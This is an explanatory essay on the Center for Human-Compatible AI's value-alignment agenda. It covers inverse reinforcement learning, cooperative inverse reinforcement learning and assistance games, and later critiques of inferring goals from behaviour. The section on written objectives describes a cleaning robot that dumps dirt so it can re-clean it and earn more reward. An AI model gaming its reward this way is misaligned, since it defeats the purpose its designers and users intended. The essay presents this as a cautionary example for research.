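# The founding research agenda of the Center for Human-Compatible AI: value alignment and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

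## How the Center framed the alignment problem in 2016

The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, whose members study how to build AI systems that act in people's interests. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, founded the center in 2016. Engineers usually write down an objective and build a machine that achieves it as well as possible. Russell and his colleagues proposed a machine whose objective is whatever people want. It would start out uncertain what that is and learn about it from what people do.

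In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell said that the most convincing argument for worrying about advanced AI had to do with value alignment, the problem of making a machine's actions serve what the people around it value. The Center was concerned that someone would build a system that is extremely good at maximizing a score, and that the score would turn out to be slightly wrong. This failure doesn't require malice, and a more capable system makes the result worse.

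### The launch

Berkeley announced the Center on 29 August 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Russell led it. His co-investigators at Berkeley were the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern joined from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from the University of Michigan.

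Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommended $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the Center could use $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and later roughly $7 million a year. He had some other funding, including $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but little of it was still available for a new center.

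Open Philanthropy funded the Center more to build a field than to support any one research idea. Its staff expected a well-funded center at a major university to draw in new researchers and establish AI safety as a normal part of machine learning. They also thought Russell was more focused on the risks that concerned them than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. They estimated a 50% chance that, two years later, the Center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would consider the Center's reputation reasonably good. That spending level was nearly twice the grant's yearly average. In 2021, Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five more years.

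The funder named four topics that the Center might take up. The first was value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning (explained below) from sources such as text and video. The second was how to define values in terms that are themselves vague or hard to observe, like "health" and "death". The third was the structure of human value systems, including what follows from people's limited powers of calculation and their inconsistency, an issue that critics of the agenda later pressed. The fourth was a set of conceptual questions about ideal values, trade-offs between people, and whether values stay stable over time.

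*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues, 2016), which contains the agenda's central mathematical model, was posted on 9 June, almost twelve weeks before the Center launched. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a graduate student, and Russell was the fourth author. The technical work followed Russell's worry, but not everyone at the Center started from it. Selman told Carmichael, in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, that the most concrete risk was an arms race in autonomous weapons, which could happen even if every weapon did exactly what its owners intended.

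### Reward functions, policies and learning from behavior

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a machine learns how to act from rewards and punishments. Its standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the ways the world can be), a set of actions, and the probability that each action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An MDP also has a reward function, R(s, a), which assigns a number to how good it is to take action a in state s.

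A policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each situation. Following a policy produces a run of states and actions, and the agent's total is

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest total on average. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward function and the machine looks for the policy. Russell's example for Quanta Magazine was a program that learned to play Atari games: its designers gave it the score, and it found ways to make the score bigger.

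In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine observes someone's behavior and infers the reward function behind it. Russell described a domestic robot that watches someone get out of bed, grind brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then look happy. The robot should conclude that this person values coffee in the morning.

The reason to have a machine infer a reward function instead of just copying behavior is that a reward function carries over to new situations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates this with a self-driving car that learns from human driving data how much weight to give each feature of a situation. A car that knew how the driver trades speed against safety could work out what to do at an unfamiliar junction, where memorized moves would help little.

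However, many reward functions fit the same behavior, which Ng and Russell (2000) already treated as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, since it makes every policy equally good. They used rules of thumb to choose among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

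### What goes wrong with a written objective

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with a warning from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". He compared such machines to magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum output and bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles.

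The 2016 paper shortens Wiener's sentence and omits his reason for thinking that people could not interfere, which was that the machine would finish, irrevocably, before anyone had the information to stop it. People could therefore avoid the danger he described either by keeping the ability to intervene or by getting the purpose right. The Center's founders worked on the purpose, and Russell later argued that the right kind of purpose would also preserve the ability to intervene.

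The paper's other two illustrations are King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a vacuum robot from Russell's textbook, whose designer gives it a seemingly reasonable reward for cleaning up dirt. Suppose the robot earns one point for each patch it cleans, the room has three dirty patches, and it has a hundred steps to act. Cleaning the room and stopping earns three points. Repeatedly cleaning a patch and dumping the dirt back out earns about fifty, so a robot that maximizes its reward correctly will do that.

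If a cleaning robot dumps dirt so that it can clean it up again, a designer who notices can reward a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning. But each repair addresses only the mistake somebody noticed, and the new rule has gaps of its own. At the Center's launch, Russell described a domestic robot that cleans the bath with the mother's white dress because nothing in its instructions ranks a clean dress above a clean bath.

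### The argument for an uncertain machine

Russell put the positive proposal as three principles in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in June 2016. The machine's only purpose is to realize human values; it is uncertain at first what they are; and it learns about them from the choices people make. With the reasons for them filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

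1. A capable machine pursues the objective its designers give it, including whatever they got wrong.
2. People cannot write down their own objectives correctly.
3. So the machine's objective should be the human's objective, which the machine does not know.
4. Human behavior is evidence about that objective, so the machine can learn it.

Some people would avoid the problem by building AI systems without explicit goals. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of conference slides, Russell (2017) answered that "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel." He also pointed out that economics, statistics, operations research and control theory, like AI, take the objective as given from outside and leave open where it comes from and whether it is right.

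Taken literally, the claim that people cannot write down their objectives is the weakest of the four. The Midas and vacuum robot examples show that people make mistakes, but not that every attempt must fail, and manufacturers can usually correct a bad reward function in a later version of a household appliance. The claim is stronger under Wiener's condition, where the machine is powerful enough that people cannot undo the first mistake. Russell also argued that ordinary products need value alignment, since a single domestic robot that cooked the family cat would put its whole industry out of business.

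The original part is the move to an unknown objective. Russell observed that AI researchers had treated uncertainty as central since the early 1980s but had largely ignored uncertainty about the objective itself. This was understandable, because uncertainty about the objective changes nothing in a standard decision problem. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance its owner wants coffee and a 40% chance she wants tea, and it earns one point for the right drink and none for the wrong one. If it can learn nothing more, it makes coffee, just as a robot certain about coffee would. If it can wait and see which tin she reaches for, its expected score rises from 0.6 to nearly 1, so it should wait unless the delay lowers its score by more than about 0.4. Uncertainty about the objective matters once the world contains further evidence about it, and for Russell the chief evidence was human action.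 He also concluded that this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone.

Later criticism has focused mainly on that conclusion and on the premise that behavior is evidence of what people want. Russell conceded part of the second point in Scientific American, writing that people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions do not always reflect their values. *IRL in General Environments*, a short later proposal, raises a more basic objection, that IRL researchers often do not specify how a machine would turn raw observations into a record of human actions. The argument also refers to a single person, "the human". When Quanta Magazine asked about people whose values differ, Russell suggested that machines might err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, and said that this could be difficult.

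The earliest critics of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* raised narrower objections. One reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, found the theorems not especially deep and thought the paper's main value depended on how realistic its model was. Another wanted an experiment with real data. Both had a point, since the paper's evidence came from a small worked example and a simulated grid.

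### Two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning

A direct way to use IRL for alignment is to have the robot watch people, work out their reward function and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with this approach.

One problem with using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for value alignment is that the robot would end up wanting coffee for itself. The reward function that IRL infers from a person's morning routine rewards the agent for drinking coffee, and if the designers give the robot that function as its own, the agent is the robot. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats this as easy to fix. The robot's objective is fixed from the start as maximizing reward for the human, and as the robot learns, it updates its estimate of what the human finds rewarding.

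The other, deeper fault of IRL is its assumption that the person acts as if nobody were learning from her. She does the task efficiently, and the robot infers her goal from her movements. But someone who knows that a robot is watching, and who will benefit from what it learns, has good reason to behave differently. She might show it where the spare coffee is, although the jar on the counter is full. A robot running plain IRL would misread that detour, because it would assume she opened the cupboard only for something she needed right then. Plain IRL also gives the robot no way to ask a question or to try the coffee machine itself while she watches. Efficient demonstrations can teach poorly, and better inference from them will not fix that. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" therefore puts the robot and the human in a game in which both work for the human's reward and only the human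 knows what it is.

### Employers, employees and robots

Economists had long studied a similar difficulty between people, called the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, has to design incentives that lead an agent, such as an employee, to act for the principal's benefit, and these incentives often fail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1975 article by the management scholar Steven Kerr whose title describes the usual mistake, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Rewarding a vacuum robot for each patch it cleans is an example of this mistake.

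The Center's researchers saw one large difference between employees and robots, which is that employees have desires of their own. Even if an employer could describe the ideal day's work perfectly, an employee might still prefer to go home early, and her contract has to deal with that. On the researchers' account, a robot has no such preferences, and its misalignment comes entirely from missing information. It would disappear if the designers could state the correct reward function. The researchers could therefore model the relationship as cooperation, in which the two sides need to communicate well but don't need to bargain or guard against each other.

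"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" stipulates that the robot's only reward is the human's. Whether an actual machine would have that objective depends on whether engineers can build it that way. Russell was open about the assumption. He planned to define a formal problem, suppose that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, prove that the human is better off with the robot, and then move the theory gradually toward reality. A machine that emerged from training with some other goal would be closer to the employee in economists' models, who has goals of his own, and explaining to it more clearly what people want would not be enough. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters rather than obeyed them, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together."

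## The game in which only the human knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their game between a human and a robot cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Later researchers mostly use the term "assistance games", which covers a wider class. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes CIRL as the base case of that class.

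### The parts of the game

The table lists the parts of a CIRL game next to the main example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, the human and the robot make office supplies, and the robot doesn't know how much the human values paperclips compared with staples.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states the world can be in | How many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is |
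| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each |
| Aᴿ | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items always join the stock |
| θ, from a set Θ | The reward parameter, which describes what the human wants and which only she sees | A number from 0 to 1: a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ |
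| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The shared reward | θ × paperclips made + (1 − θ) × staples made |
| P₀(s, θ) | The prior over starting states and reward parameters | Every θ is equally likely |
| γ | The discount on later rewards | 1, so both rounds count equally |

The example lasts two rounds. Only the human's action counts in the first and only the robot's in the second, as when an apprentice watches and then works alone.

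In the general game, play begins with a random draw from the prior, which fixes the starting state and θ. The human sees both, and the robot sees only the state. In each round the players choose their actions at the same time, collect the shared reward and see what the other did. The transition probabilities then give the next state, while θ stays the same. The robot revises its belief about θ by Bayes' rule:

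new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a human with this θ would act as she did

If a human with one value of θ is twice as likely to take an action as a human with another value, seeing that action doubles the robot's odds for the first value relative to the second. The robot therefore needs a model of how the human's actions depend on what she wants.

The reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning. Both help only because a better-informed robot earns more of the shared reward. In 2014, Fern and colleagues had described a similar assistant in a model called the hidden-goal MDP, but they treated the person as part of the environment, so the model left out her incentive to teach.

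A NIPS reviewer found it strange that the human would know the probability distribution her own θ came from, and suggested reading P₀ as the robot's prior belief. That reading is more natural, but the human still has to know the prior. Otherwise she can't predict what the robot will conclude from her actions, and so can't choose them to teach it.

### Reducing two players to one

Cooperative games in which each player has private information are hard to solve. General algorithms for them can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which never changes.

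Theorem 1 of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this fact to replace the two players with one, a coordinator that sees what both players see, but not θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a list of instructions for every possible θ, such as "if you prefer staples, make two staples; if you prefer paperclips, make two paperclips". The human looks up her own θ on the list and acts. The coordinator sees what she did and updates its belief about θ.

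The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state and acts on its belief about it. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| of them. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The robot doesn't have to remember the history of play, because its belief contains everything useful that the history revealed about θ.

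However, the reduced problem has far more actions. In each round, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a list of instructions for the human, one for each possible value of θ, which gives |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| options. With three actions for each player and ten values of θ, that is 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options. With twenty values, it is more than ten billion.

One NIPS reviewer called the theory "quite straightforward", and another thought the proof of Theorem 1 was either wrong or unclear. The first comment is fair, since the theorem applies a method that Nayyar and colleagues published in 2013 for a much broader class of problems. For the same reason, the theorem is unlikely to be wrong, even if the proof is unclear, and later algorithms build on it.

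A more serious limit is that real people have no coordinator. The optimal pair of policies is the best that the human and robot could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ. Engineers can program a robot's policy but not its owner's, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called such coordination "clearly infeasible in reality". They left open how two independent players would arrive at policies that fit each other. Some games also have several optimal pairs, and the two may do badly if the human follows one and the robot follows another.

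Hadfield-Menell later studied an extreme case, in which a robot helps someone choose among slot machines while she is still learning their payouts. She can use her choices purely as a code for what she has learned so far. The pair can learn as well as possible if the robot knows the code, but they can do arbitrarily badly if it interprets her choices using a different one.

### Paperclips and staples

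Suppose θ = 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. She earns 1.02 by making two staples and 1.00 by making one of each. In an expert demonstration, the human maximizes her immediate reward and ignores what a watching robot will learn, so here she makes two staples.

A robot that expects expert demonstrations concludes from the two staples that θ is below 0.5. It considers all such values equally likely, so their average is 0.25. Under Theorem 2 of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, once the robot is working alone and can learn nothing more, it should act as if θ equaled its average. At θ = 0.25, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. To this human they are worth only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, and the total for both rounds is 46.92.

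Suppose she makes one of each instead. An expert would do that only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each. Those are worth 50, which brings the total to 51. She gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.10 in the second.

The same comparison shows when one of each is the better choice. If θ is below 0.5, two staples lead to a total of 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ), while one of each always leads to 51. One of each is at least as good when

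92(1 − θ) ≤ 51, which means θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446.

When θ is above 0.5, the human's alternative is to make two paperclips, which leads to a total of 92θ, so one of each is at least as good up to θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. The human's best response is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is in [41/92, 51/92], whereas an expert would do so only at θ = 0.5. The robot has no reason to change its behavior in reply, because its average θ after one of each is still 0.5. After two staples the average falls to about 0.22, which still favors making 90 staples.

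The arithmetic above is enough to prove Theorem 3, which states that in some games, expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects it. A NIPS reviewer did object that the published proof was not mathematically sound.

The gain in this example is small, though. Averaged over all values of θ, expert demonstration yields 69 and teaching about 69.27. A robot that could see θ directly would raise the average only to 69.28, so teaching captures nearly all of the available improvement. It changes the human's action in only about 11% of cases.

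Another reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and robot having different abilities. In this example it does, because a robot with the same three options as the human could copy her expert choice and always be right, so teaching would gain nothing. But a robot with the same abilities may still face a different situation from the one demonstrated, as it did in the paper's experiment.

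### Teaching on a grid

In the experiment, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid, starting from the middle, for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random cell and moved by itself. The reward in each cell was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest at a known point on the map and weaker farther away. The weights made up θ, and the robot had to infer them from the path it had seen. It used maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that treats the human as noisily rational, meaning that she usually chooses the better option and is less likely to make errors that lose more reward.

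Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an expert, who maximized her own reward during the demonstration, with a teacher. Computing the perfect lesson was too slow, so the teacher used an approximation. She chose the path with the highest value of

reward along the path − η × (mismatch in features)²

The mismatch is the distance between the feature totals along her path and the totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with her θ. The constant η sets how much reward she will give up to be informative. On a map with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides its location.

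The researchers ran both kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly sampled reward parameters. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot would have earned if it had known θ minus the reward it did earn. Teaching beat expert demonstration on regret and on two measures of how far the robot's estimate was from the truth, with F > 962 on all three. The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the random variation in the data, so a value this high rules out chance but doesn't measure the size of the improvement.

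A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed the human to be. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed moderate rationality. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration. One that expects perfect behavior also has trouble, because many different reward functions have the same best path and the human cannot tell it which one is hers.

The experiment's main weakness was that it included no real people. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would learn, which few people know about any machine. One NIPS reviewer also asked whether teaching did better only because the robot saw a single demonstration. That plausibly explains at least part of the difference, since several expert paths from different starting points would have covered more of the map.

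### Solving larger games

The first obstacle to larger games was the huge set of possible instructions for the human. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) showed how to avoid searching it in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A plan for the robot specifies how it will respond to each human action, so an algorithm evaluating that plan can compute the human's best action for each θ directly and discard every other list of instructions. This cuts the number of actions to consider from |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| to |Aᴿ| without losing the optimal solution. The method also works with a human who makes mistakes, as long as her choices depend on how valuable each action is.

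The researchers tested the method on a cooking game in which the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With three recipes and two ingredients, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved even the six-recipe game in about 0.3 seconds.

The solutions included teaching, which nobody had programmed. In a game where the goal was either a sandwich or a soup, a human who wanted soup started with tomatoes, which the sandwich didn't need. A human who wanted the sandwich did nothing on her first turn, because any useful ingredient might have misled the robot. These human-robot pairs always made the right dish, whereas pairs that used plain IRL failed up to half the time. But the advantage depended on the human's cooperation. In another test, pairs succeeded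 more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, about 70% when she was rational but didn't teach, and about 40% when she neither taught nor chose rationally. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study, which they described as very preliminary, and saw signs that real people do teach.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tackles a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten block types, and each player has more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any moment. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The score rises by one point for each correct block placement or removal and falls by one for each mistake.

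The researchers fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to be the best response to it, rather than looking for an optimal pair of policies. This approach requires neither lists of instructions nor an agreement in advance, but the result depends on how well the model matches real people. Their best model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people, while models that assumed near-optimal behavior produced the worst assistants.

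A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this task. Because the assistant didn't know the plan, it lost points for most of the blocks it placed early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, then uses those predictions to simulate possible moves. With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

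Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their assistant with two that followed the early stages of language-model training. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, and the other was trained the same way and then fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant. In these tests, they simulated the human with their best human model.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Built by assistant |
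|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation assistant 1.7 and an expert human assistant 4.0. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

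This is good evidence that assistance games can work with real people on a sizable problem, but weaker evidence that they beat the usual way of training AI assistants. The imitation assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help. The study also lacked a full comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training favors the kind they prefer. The researchers thought people would find it very hard to judge single moves in Minecraft, since more than half of an assistant's actions are just steps in some direction.

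### Results from 2026

Two papers from July 2026 bear on the problem of coordination. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied how a robot goes wrong when it assumes expert demonstration. Suppose a human wants shape A, but the robot gives A only a 30% chance and shape B 70%. The next efficient move for A is a block at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's belief in A becomes

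0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × ½) ≈ 0.46,

which is still below one half, so the robot goes on to finish B. A block on top would also lead to B, so neither move gets her the shape she wants. A robot that expects to be taught would take the side block as a sign of A, because someone who wanted B could have made that clearer by using the top.

In games where both players can work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, a short calculation provably finds an optimal pair of policies. It starts with an expert human and computes the robot's best response to her, then the human's best response to that robot, and finally the robot's best response to the human's new policy. Other assistance games remain too hard to solve exactly while a robot is operating.

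In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human and the assistant learn separately over many rounds, with no agreement beforehand. They proved that the pair's average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most experts believe is false. The guarantee doesn't cover people who behave in their own way, because the human also has to follow a particular algorithm, which plans for both players and then carries out her part.

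Assistance games have had little influence on how companies train large language models. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a former intern at the Center thought these games were too hard to apply to large models, and noted that a much cruder use of human preferences had become the default by 2022. That method had no human acting alongside the AI.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to language models without extra training. Earlier algorithms could not handle goals stated in ordinary language. In this method, a language model proposes several readings of a user's request and weighs them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. The assistant asks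 the question only if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

On a test of household planning, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. A language model simulated the users, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with people. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the assistant often calculated that it was better to answer first and wait for the correction.

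## Whether behavior reveals what people want

The robot in a CIRL game needs a rule that connects the human's actions to her goal, and in the paperclip example its designers could supply one. Nobody has a rule like that for real people, who forget things, put off work and misjudge risks.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the missing rule is the hard part. In his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants." He thought this problem was wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

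The table predicts the person perfectly, but a machine that follows it only does what she would have done, mistakes included. That is enough for a machine meant to drive as well as an expert. A machine meant to run a company better than any person has to depart from the table in the right places, and the table does not show where those are.

Suppose someone pays for a gym membership every month and never goes. A helpful machine would get her to go if staying home is her mistake, but cancel the membership if paying is. Both explanations predict her behavior perfectly, so observing more of it won't decide between them. Nor will the usual method in machine learning, which is to improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. Christiano concluded that the model of human error is "the main affair" in IRL, because it determines which parts of a person's behavior the machine keeps and which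 it discards as mistakes.

He accepted that IRL works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. In other domains, he expected that describing how people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as describing human behavior completely.

### Wrong assumptions about a person

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans considered IRL with less ideal data. They called it a promising approach but warned about misspecification, an error in the assumptions built into the robot. The robot might be wrong about what a person could do, what she knew, or what she was planning in the long run.

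For example, a woman walks to a cafe, finds it closed and goes home. A robot that assumes she knew the opening hours will rule out that she went for coffee and conclude that she wanted a walk. Seeing her do this every week would only make it more confident.

They also simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. Finishing early is slightly better, so a fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. Alice does it on the last day. After she had waited six days, an algorithm that modeled her as noisily rational assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second algorithm never did, because the researchers knew to allow for hyperbolic discounting, a bias toward immediate rewards that makes people put off unpleasant work.

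More accurate prediction may not reveal such an error. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99% of her days correctly. A model with the right goal but a few small mistakes about how she pursues it could easily predict less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans conceded that the details of how she works might reveal her goal, but noted that in language modeling, simple statistics of word sequences had long predicted text better than models based on grammar.

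### One choice, opposite explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) stated this difficulty as a theorem in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, first posted in December 2017. They described a person by a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The robot sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

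Take someone who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Her choice | What the robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the better option | 1 | −1 | Tea | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the worse option | −1 | 1 | Tea | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea whatever it is worth | 0 | 0 | Tea | Either |

Observing a person in more situations doesn't reveal what she wants, because an anti-rational person with reward −R acts exactly as a rational person with reward R does in every situation. More generally, for any reward function, there is an indifferent planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior, so behavior alone rules out no reward function.

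If the robot brings tea and the anti-rational explanation is true, the woman gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Bringing coffee risks the same loss if the rational explanation is true. Flipping a coin to choose gives an average loss of 1 under either explanation. This is the smallest worst-case loss the robot can achieve, and it could have flipped the coin without watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every policy has a worst-case loss at least half as large as the greatest loss any policy could cause.

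Nobody thinks that people systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, but the usual scientific preference for simple explanations doesn't rule this out. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program, the anti-rational explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the rational one. Some absurd explanations are even shorter than the sensible one. "Whatever this person does is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0" takes little more code than a description of the person's behavior, while a sensible explanation must also contain information about the person's mistakes. The argument about minus signs needs almost no assumptions, but this one assumes that a short program could not work out the mistakes from the behavior, which is plausible but unproven.

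A robot may still be able to learn people's goals, but the theorem means that it needs some assumptions it cannot get from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann called these normative assumptions and compared the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. In their example, a contestant in a spelling bee begins the word "normative" with N, O, A, then curses and blushes. If the designers have told the robot that embarrassment is a sign of a mistake, it can infer that he wanted to spell the word correctly. People agree fairly well about which behavior is irrational, so designers could draw on those shared judgments. They would still have to be careful that the robot didn't just learn to minimize embarrassment.

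### Which errors matter

Researchers who use IRL do make such assumptions. The most common is that people are noisily rational, so that the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(β × value of the action)

where the value is the total reward the action can lead to, and β says how rational the person is. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she makes fewer mistakes.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in this model are harmless when the robot has unlimited data. With the wrong value of β, the robot still ranks all policies correctly. It also still finds the best policy if the person's mistakes follow a different pattern than the model assumes, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. By contrast, a robot that assumes she is perfectly rational can be misled by any error in that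 assumption.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong picture of how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in reverse. If the robot is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions change the world, the reward function it infers is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. In 2023 Skalse and Abate had expected small errors of this kind to have small effects.

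A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward function includes a payment of 900 for entering the kitchen and a charge of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone who discounts each step by 0.90, the two cancel:

900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0

Suppose a robot infers a person's rewards from her behavior and assumes that her discount factor is 0.90 per step. It cannot rule out a reward function that adds 900 for visiting the kitchen and subtracts 1,000 one step later, because at that discount the two amounts cancel and have no effect on her behavior. If the correct discount is 0.91, the same visit is worth 900 − 910 = −10. When her other rewards are around 1, a machine that plans with the correct discount and this reward function will give up almost any other reward to avoid the kitchen. If the two amounts are larger, an even smaller error in the discount does the same damage.

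Skalse and Abate also found that tiny differences in observed behavior can correspond to opposite reward functions. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of distance between reward functions ignores how strong a preference is. Someone who picks tea 51% of the time and someone who picks it 49% of the time behave almost identically, and neither cares much, but their preferences count as complete opposites under this measure.

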